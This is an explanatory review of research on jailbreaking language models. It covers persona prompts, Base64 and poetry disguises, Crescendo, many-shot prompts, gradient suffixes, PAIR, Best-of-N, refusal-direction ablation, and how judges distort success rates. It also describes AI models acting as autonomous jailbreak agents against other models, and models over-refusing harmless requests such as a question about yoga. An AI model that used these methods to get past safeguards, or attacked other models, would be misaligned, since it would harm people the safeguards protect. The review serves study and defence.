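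Mismatched generalisation occurs because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities in areas where it wasn't trained to refuse. The clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests in a Base64 attack, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its replies were too muddled to classify. The more capable models were more vulnerable, and Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. They also concluded that a filter less capable than the model it guards will miss requests that only the model can read.

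They tested 30 methods on 32 requests and labelled the replies by hand. The requests came from the developers' own safety tests, so the models' training had probably addressed them. The best combination of techniques worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and at least one attack worked on each model for every request. They also tried 317 other requests that both models refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. An answer counted as a success if it was harmful and on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

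The two explanations are more useful for suggesting attacks than for predicting which ones will fail. Two role-play prompts in the study told the model to be unethical, yet one succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and the other on none, a difference the explanations don't account for. The best attacks also exploited both weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to attribute their success to either. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models or their training data, and they described their evidence as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the account as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. A successful combination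 would fit the hypothesis, but it could also succeed because several weak pushes towards compliance add up, without any gap in the training.

### Safety that depends on the first few words

An agreeable opening may matter so much because safety training could succeed in ordinary use by changing little more than the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then started each of the base model's answers with a refusal phrase. Although this model had no safety training, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% with the most effective phrase, which suggests that it could already continue a refusal once one was started.

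To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the two models' predictions at each position $k$ of a harmful answer:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $\pi$ is a model's probability distribution over the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions become more different. It was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts much as the base model would.

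A product of probabilities shows how training can arrive at this. Write $h_1$ for the first token of a harmful answer $h$ and $h_{>1}$ for the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If a model never begins a harmful answer, it can't produce the whole answer in normal use, even if it would always continue once it had begun. Ordinary training does little to teach the model to stop partway. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that training would penalize.

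When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. They then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, which is good evidence that shallow training caused this weakness. But shallow training doesn't explain all of the model's vulnerability, because an automated attack that searches for a string that makes the model begin by agreeing still succeeded 18.4% of the time on the same set of instructions, down from 36.5%.

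Shallow training explains why an attacker gains so much from controlling the opening of an answer. It explains Base64 attacks less well, because a model that answers an encoded request may never have started to refuse, and the missing refusal still needs an explanation. The experiments also used small models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) nevertheless describes current safety training as shallow. Its defence still intervenes near the start of the answer, but replaces the stock refusal with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision.

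### A direction for refusal

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for refusal in its internal activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations of a model over 128 harmful instructions and again over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

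The result is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the vector that worked best. When they erased the activations' component along this direction throughout the model, chatbots that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added the vector, chatbots refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

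Erasing a direction requires access to the model's internals, but a prompt may have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues took one string from an automated attack and appended it to harmful requests. Activations along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left them high. Parts of the model that normally attended to the harmful instruction attended to the string instead. If handwritten jailbreaks work the same way, they all ultimately keep these activations low. But the test covered only one string and one small model, and it can't explain why a persona or a poem would lower the activations.

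Arditi and colleagues were also unsure whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger. According to the survey in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This finding is relevant to the two explanations from 2023. If a jailbreak works because objectives compete, one would expect the model to represent the request as harmful and answer anyway. If it works because safety training never covered that kind of text, the model might not represent the request as harmful at all. The explanation could differ from one jailbreak to another.

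Researchers still use the method on newer models, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). But the claim that there is a single refusal direction has weakened. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety and refusals of tasks the model can't do, and found distinct directions. Steering along any of them still had much the same effect: the model refused more bad requests, but also more good ones.

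Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to make refusal less concentrated by gradually disabling the neurons most responsible for it while training the model to keep refusing without them. Across four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, this made erasing the refusal direction much less effective. It also helped against a broad range of prompt jailbreaks, although the training included no examples of them. So the concentration of refusal probably helps prompt jailbreaks succeed, though some of the gain may have come from the extra safety training.

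### Personas and fiction

The best-known handwritten jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which appeared on Reddit in 2022. It asks ChatGPT to play a character who has no rules. Wei and colleagues attribute its success to competing objectives. The prompt gives dense instructions for playing the part, which a model trained to follow instructions tends to obey. It also requires a fixed label at the start of each in-character answer, which displaces the usual opening of a refusal. The fictional setting may also make it less clear whether the model's rules apply. Having the model refuse all role-play would remove that ambiguity, but it would also block legitimate uses such as writing convincing villains.

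Wei and colleagues tested four popular prompts of this type from a website where people shared jailbreaks. The most successful obtained answers to 97% of the harmful requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% from GPT-4, but none from Claude v1.3. Only one of the four worked on Claude, for 9% of requests. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude seems to have learned to recognise the format more than the harm, because it also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature asked within the same role-play. Other attacks still worked on every request in the set.

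Developers can train a model to resist a jailbreak prompt once it circulates. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) cites studies in which most publicly shared jailbreaks had already stopped working. A plausible pretext is harder to block. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the security company LayerX had got Claude to attack a computer network by calling the attack a "pentest", an authorised test of the network's defences. The method still worked weeks after LayerX had told Anthropic about it. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney similarly got a commercial model to write a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling it a simulation.

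In the pentest case, the conflict between objectives also exists outside the model, because real security testers make the same request in the same words and Anthropic wants to serve them. A model can't tell from the conversation alone who is lying, so closing the loophole would also block people who are defending networks. These reports show that pretexts still worked on some commercial models in 2026, but they give no success rates and don't show that old character prompts such as DAN still work.

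### Encodings, rare languages and verse

Disguising a harmful request works only if the model can still understand it and its safety training doesn't cover the disguise. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 was at the limit of its ability when they wrote requests in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of the requests, and 62% of its replies were unclear. They expected that a later model might read the cipher reliably, in which case safety training would have to cover it too.

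Rare languages raise the same problem, because a model may understand a language in which it has seen hardly any refusals. Developers have claimed that safety training carries over between languages. Wei and colleagues thought the success of Base64 was a reason to be cautious about how far it carries over, but they did not measure translation by itself. The original result on a refusal direction also leaves the question open because, as *Minionese* points out, it was for English.

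In the largest test of a disguise, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each of which conveyed a harmful request through imagery and ended with an instruction. The requests concerned weapons, hacking, manipulation and the loss of human control over AI. The team sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies, with no follow-up messages. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe.

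Since these poems were written by hand, their success might have depended on the writers' skill. To check, Bisconti and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful prompts as verse. The prompts came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8.1% for the prose originals to 43.1% for the verse versions. The table shows the results for some of the models.

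| Model | 20 handmade poems | 1,200 prompts in prose | The same prompts in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Mistral Large | 85% | 20.8% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 75% | 5.3% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
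| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

"Universal" is too strong a word for these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to requests in verse than to requests in prose, and the effect on OpenAI's GPT-5 family was small. A model's vulnerability was more closely related to which company made it than to its size, so some developers' training or safeguards seem to help.

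Bisconti and colleagues also noticed that smaller models often refused more, and suggested that they may fail to understand the request in a poem. That would fit the Base64 result. But the evidence is thin, because GPT-5 nano, mini and GPT-5 differed by a single poem each on the handmade set, and Claude Opus 4.1 resisted better than the smaller Sonnet 4.5.

Three of the tested models, all open-weight, classified each reply as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people checked a sample. Any compliant engagement with a harmful request counted as unsafe, even if the reply wasn't useful. Bisconti and colleagues say their rates are probably a lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they also acknowledge that AI judges tend to overstate harm. The comparison between prose and verse is more trustworthy than either rate alone because the same judges scored both.

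The share of replies counted as unsafe rose most for requests that threatened somebody's privacy, from 8.1% to 52.8%. A reply could count as unsafe because it explained how to find private information or made some up, so the rise doesn't mean that the models revealed anyone's real data.

The researchers attribute the effect to mismatched generalisation, in which safety training uses harmful requests in prose and the ability to refuse them doesn't carry over to verse. They did not separate metre from metaphor or narrative, so the cause might be poetic form or simply the indirect wording. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), which applies the idea to Portuguese, also connects the effect to Wei and colleagues' work and notes that the poetry study had not yet been peer reviewed. In a 2026 Indian Express article, Bisconti describes poetry as only one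 of many styles that would work. His published rates are for models from 2025 and earlier, with the providers' default settings, and cannot be applied to the frontier models of 2026.

### Gradual steering over several turns

The attacks so far can all fit in one message, but Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues developed at Microsoft, spreads the request over a conversation. The user starts with a general question about a subject, asks about something in the reply, and continues in small steps until the model produces what it would have refused at the start. Each message can look harmless by itself, and the user may never state the goal, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect.

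The attack exploits the model's tendency to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially its own. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small favour makes somebody more likely to agree to a larger one. The explanation can be more literal for a language model, because its earlier answers are part of the text it continues, and after several helpful replies on a subject, another is likely. Safety training that consists mostly of single requests would give a model little practice at refusing in the middle of a cooperative conversation.

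The researchers manually tested ten tasks on each of seven systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3. The tasks ranged from a profane rant about inflation to instructions for making an illegal drug. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system. In two of these, a filter blocked the output, so they confirmed the jailbreak on a version of the model without the filter. They allowed themselves up to four attempts per task and could go back and reword a message after a refusal. The results therefore show that a persistent person could jailbreak these systems, but not how often a typical attempt would work.

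In one conversation they steered the model into adding quotations from the Harry Potter books to a text it had already written. Gradual steering can therefore get a model to break a rule about copyrighted text as well as one about violence. A few quotations are weak evidence of memorisation, however, because famous lines appear all over the web.

A defence that works against single messages may be much less effective against a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model protected by "circuit breakers", a kind of training that disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers. In earlier work, unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded against such protection 3.8% of the time on average. Automated versions of Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time, according to an AI scorer. The two figures come from different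 tests, and the scorer's verdicts did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand to confirm the weakness was real.

Crescendo remains a standard test. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how adversarial conversations develop, uses it with a limit of eight exchanges, and Kumari cites Microsoft as saying that the attack can get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Its continued use suggests that it still works on some models, but neither source gives a success rate for the leading models of 2026.

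### Long runs of fabricated examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues identified, the attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a new question. The Context Compliance Attack is similar but fabricates only one assistant reply. Many-shot attacks use over 100, according to Russinovich and colleagues. They became practical when developers extended the amount of text a model can process at once.

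Many-shot jailbreaks exploit in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes this as one of the most useful features of language models. An operator may use it, for example, to show a chatbot how to format invoices. The same ability lets a model pick up the pattern "this assistant answers everything", so many-shot jailbreaking is another case where a useful capability competes with refusal.

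Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law. The quantity they measured is the negative log-likelihood of the forbidden answer, which is the same kind of sum that pre-training minimises. It is high when the model is unlikely to give the answer. With $n$ examples in the prompt,

$$-\log p(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is ½ and that the left side is 8 when there are four examples. The probability of the forbidden answer is then $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. Each time the attacker uses four times as many examples, the left side halves. With 16 examples the probability is 1.8%, with 64 it is 13.5%, and with 256 it is 37%. A smooth law can therefore look like a sudden failure, because the probability stays negligible for a while and then climbs quickly.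 A test with only a few examples could make a vulnerable model look safe.

Under this formula, a lasting defence has to lower $\alpha$ or limit the length of the prompt. If extra training doubles $C$ but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the attacker in this example can get back to the same probability with four times as many examples.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it is not specific to the models that Anil and colleagues used. The reason for the power law is less clear. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) argues that earlier studies established the vulnerability without explaining it. It likens a long run of harmful examples to temporary fine-tuning that gradually shifts the model's behaviour, and proposes a single safe demonstration to counter the shift. The paper treats many-shot jailbreaking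 as an unsolved problem. Longer context windows leave attackers more room for examples, but the published power law doesn't give the values of $C$ and $\alpha$ for the newest production models, or show how many such prompts their filters would stop.

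## How do automated searches find jailbreaks?

A program can automate the trial and error of writing a jailbreak by hand. It generates many candidate inputs, measures how close each one comes to producing a forbidden answer, and keeps the most promising. What it can measure depends on the attacker's access to the model.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko distinguish white-box from black-box attackers. A white-box attacker, such as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, has the model's parameters and can inspect its activations. A black-box attacker, such as an ordinary user of a production model, can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens.

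An attacker with white-box access to a model hardly needs a jailbreak prompt, because they can erase the model's refusal direction instead. But a prompt found on an open-weight model may also work on a production model whose parameters the attacker has never seen.

### Suffixes found with gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the trick of getting a model to start its answer by agreeing. They left the harmful request $x$ unchanged and had a program choose a suffix $s$, a short run of tokens to put after it. The program tries to minimise

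$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x, s)$$

where $y^\star$ is an agreeable opening that restates the request. Pre-training minimises the same kind of quantity by changing the parameters $\theta$, but this search keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input. The objective covers only the opening. Zou and colleagues relied on the model to continue once it had agreed, the weakness that Qi and colleagues later measured. The opening has to restate the request because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also produce a cheerful start.

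Tokens are discrete, so the program can't improve a suffix by changing a token slightly. It estimates which replacement tokens might help by using the gradient, a calculation of how small changes to the input numbers would affect $\mathcal{L}$. Replacing a whole token is a large change, so these estimates are rough. The program therefore tries a batch of promising replacements on the model, keeps the one that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ most, and repeats this for several hundred rounds.

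To find one suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues minimised the total loss over 25 harmful requests, then tested the suffix on 100 others. They counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. An older gradient method did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2.

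They also tried suffixes from open-weight models on production models, using 388 requests.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix, optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

One reason for the transfer may be that Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna partly imitates GPT-3.5, so a suffix that works on Vicuna may well work on GPT-3.5 too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked on Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 1. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. They also cite a theory from image recognition in which separately trained models learn the same fragile cues from their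 data.

When the search ran for too long, the suffix became too specialised to the models it was optimised on and worked less often on other models. A content filter in Claude's chat interface may also have lowered the attack's success rate on Claude. Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their published examples to stop working. Most such suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter can easily catch them.

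### Models that attack other models

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, uses one language model to write requests in ordinary prose for another, the target, and needs only black-box access to it. When the target refuses, the attacker model gets the refusal and a judge's score, then writes a new version. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, over 250 times fewer than the gradient method needs. In the original paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), PAIR succeeded on 50% of requests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on 73% with Gemini, but had trouble with Llama 2 and the Claude models.

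In PAIR, the target sees each new version without the earlier exchanges. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, instead let the attacker hold a ten-turn conversation with the target, much like an automated Crescendo. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Each got its goal and some advice on persuasion in a system prompt, then worked without supervision. The study used nine target models and 70 harmful requests. Three models, two of which were also targets, rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 5. Only a 5, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

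The headline success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. But a request counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring answer from any of the nine targets. Rates for individual targets ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.86% (two requests) for Claude 4 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 61%. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, repeats the 97.14% as an "overall success rate", which could mislead readers about the risk to any one model.

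As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to the target models. The highest success rate was about 4%, for DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that the conversations helped, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since four attackers with ten turns each had up to forty chances per request. A better control would repeat the plain request the same number of times.

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models gets better at breaking the safety training of other models. Results from their four attacker models only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The attackers also mostly used the kinds of persuasion their instructions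 suggested, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose. The survey also describes investigator agents, which developers train by reinforcement learning to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Some agents with only a billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models, so an attacker may not need a frontier model.

### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested a search that does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. The program makes small random changes to a request, such as to its capitalisation or spelling, sends the result to the model, and has a judge check whether the answer shows that the jailbreak worked. It repeats this until an attempt succeeds or it has made $N$ attempts. The request stays readable throughout.

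The researchers tested Best-of-N on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers reviewed every apparent success by hand. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the researchers had turned off Gemini's optional safety filter. One plain attempt per request succeeded 0.6% of the time with Claude and never with Gemini. With 100 attempts per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 50% of requests with GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% with Claude.

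On the strongest models from three companies, trying 500 randomly altered versions of each prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the unaltered prompt 500 times. But no particular change seems to work reliably. When the researchers sent the successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. They also found no clear pattern in which changes worked on which requests. Most of the successes therefore seem to come from having many chances at an unlikely answer.

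Best-of-N also combines well with other attacks. A many-shot prompt alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding it to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. Researchers have since used Best-of-N to get past refusals to recite books.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at one request has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

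$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 0.5%, one attempt will almost certainly fail. With 500 attempts, the chance that all fail is $0.995^{500}$, or about 8%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 92% of the time, even though $p$ stays the same for every attempt.

A set of test requests behaves differently, because $p$ varies from one request to another. Hughes and colleagues found that the average attack success rate (ASR) over their requests roughly followed a power law:

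$$-\log(\text{ASR}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The law for many-shot jailbreaking has the same form, but there the extra examples raise the chance that a single prompt succeeds. In Best-of-N, each attempt can keep the same small chance.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling. For any one request, the left-hand side is close to $(1-p)^N$ once $N$ is large, and that shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Their answer is that the average includes some requests with an extremely small $p$. The effect is visible with three invented groups of equal size:

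| Attempts | Requests with $p$ = 10% | Requests with $p$ = 1% | Requests with $p$ = 0.1% | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% |

The easy requests soon stop contributing to the failures, and further progress depends on harder ones. If there are always some harder requests left, the average keeps rising, but slowly. For instance, if $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure is

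$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

This is approximately a power law with $b = 1$, even though each request's chance of failure falls exponentially. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that an exponent $b$ requires the density of requests near $p = 0$ to behave like $p^{b-1}$. Llama 3 8B is the one clear exception to the power law in the Best-of-N data, and it fits their explanation. Every request succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average, and success rose faster than a power law.

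Researchers still disagree about the exact law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent changes with $N$ because very hard requests are rarer than a power law requires. Other researchers report that success eventually rises exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. That makes sense, because any finite list has a hardest request, whose exponential curve must eventually dominate. He fitted his model to 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 answers to each version, and it predicted the success rate for 10,000 versions with one answer each. But he tested only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to their embeddings, which a user of a production model can't do.

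### What a limit on attempts can achieve

How much a provider gains by limiting attempts depends on the request. If each of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, and $Np$ is much smaller than 1, the chance that at least one succeeds is approximately $Np$, so allowing a tenth as many attempts cuts the risk to about a tenth. If $p$ is 10%, reducing attempts from 1,000 to 100 makes almost no difference, because at least one of the 100 will almost certainly succeed. Even a strict limit can leave a high average success rate across many requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting attempts by 99%, from 10,000 to 100, lowered the success rate only from 78% to 41%.

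An attacker can also get around a per-account limit by spreading the attempts over several accounts, which leaves the total chance of success unchanged. However, Best-of-N leaves hundreds of similar requests and refusals in the logs, and a provider that compares accounts might notice them. If the provider then blocks the attacker, the formula no longer applies, because later attempts have no chance of success.

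If refusals were the only defense, $p$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, would have to be about one in a million to keep an attacker's chance of success on one request below 1% over 10,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that $p$ is that low for a single request, a tester would need to make roughly three million attempts without a success.

Extrapolation requires fewer attempts than running the full search. Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead estimates how $p$ varies across requests from a few attempts at each. According to the paper, the estimate is specific to the chosen set of requests and may change with a different set. The forecast could therefore mislead a provider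 whose attackers make different requests.

### How the judge changes the success rate

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which at least one answer counts as a success. It depends on the number of attempts and on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer succeeds. The gradient-guided attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 84% of requests in the original study but only 2% in the PAIR paper. The two studies used different requests and procedures, so these results don't contradict each other.

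Many early studies used a very lenient judge. This judge searches the answer for typical refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none, so nonsense can pass (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared it with a classifier trained on human preferences and with the model Qwen3-30B, which they told to score whether an answer was specific and convincing. They tested 50 requests on each of three small open-weight models. The table gives the averages for some of their attacks.

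| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Gradient-guided suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The attacks in the table also had different numbers of attempts. With the same judge, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks, as one fell from 64% to 16% and the other rose from 32% to 66%.

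Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. The success rate was 100% according to the phrase search, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the Qwen3 judge, while an informal reading by hand found about 42%. With one attempt per request, the rate had been 0% according to all three automated judges. So repetition alone can produce harmful answers from a model that normally refuses, but the phrase search gave a success rate more than twice the one found by hand.

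Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a judge's mistake is counted as a successful jailbreak. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags a harmless one with probability $f$. After $N$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is $1-(1-f)^N$. With $f$ at 0.5% and 500 attempts per request, the model would appear to fail on about 92% of requests, the same rate as a correctly judged model that gives a harmful answer on 0.5% of attempts.

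Real judges can make far more mistakes than that. The judge chosen for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, the best balance between the two errors among the candidates. MLCommons therefore grades systems relative to a fixed reference and warns against treating the absolute rates as precise.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that they do little better than chance at judging the outputs of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They corrected by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. But people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged,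 so the sample left out most obvious refusals. The judges would presumably do better on a complete set of answers.

Judges can also miss successful attacks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) surrounded harmful text with harmless framing but left the text itself unchanged. General chat models acting as judges then reversed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. A dedicated classifier resisted such changes much better, but a gradient-guided attack still fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. Gao recommends that researchers check their judge against human labels and publish its error rates with their results.

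Hughes and colleagues reviewed answers manually, which makes their Best-of-N rates more credible than most. They did count partial answers as successes if the information was relevant to the harmful request. But the judge's false positives may have lowered some rates, because the program usually stopped when the judge flagged an answer. If a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure even though further attempts might have succeeded.

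## What do models memorise, and how is it measured?

Testers measure memorisation by checking whether the model's output matches the wording of its training data, so they don't have to judge whether a passage is harmful or convincing. But few outsiders have the training data, and testers must also choose which prompts to try, how many attempts to allow and how close a match to require. These choices can change a model's measured memorisation severalfold.

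Most of the measurements below use base models, because chatbots reply to a text instead of continuing it and are harder to test.

### Two definitions

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish between discoverable and extractable memorisation. Write $\mathbb{X}$ for a model's training set and $\text{Gen}(p)$ for the text the model generates from a prompt $p$. Suppose that a document in $\mathbb{X}$ contains a beginning $p$ and, directly after it, a passage $x$. The passage is discoverably memorised if

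$$\text{Gen}(p) = x$$

so the tester supplies the true beginning and checks whether the model completes it correctly. The passage is extractably memorised if somebody without access to $\mathbb{X}$ can construct any prompt $p'$ for which $\text{Gen}(p') = x$.

Discoverable memorisation is easier to measure, at least for a developer who has the training set. Researchers often treat it as an upper limit on what an attacker could obtain, since an attacker usually doesn't know how a training document begins. The limit isn't strict, because a model that can't complete a passage from its true beginning may still produce it in response to another prompt.

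### The chance of getting a passage

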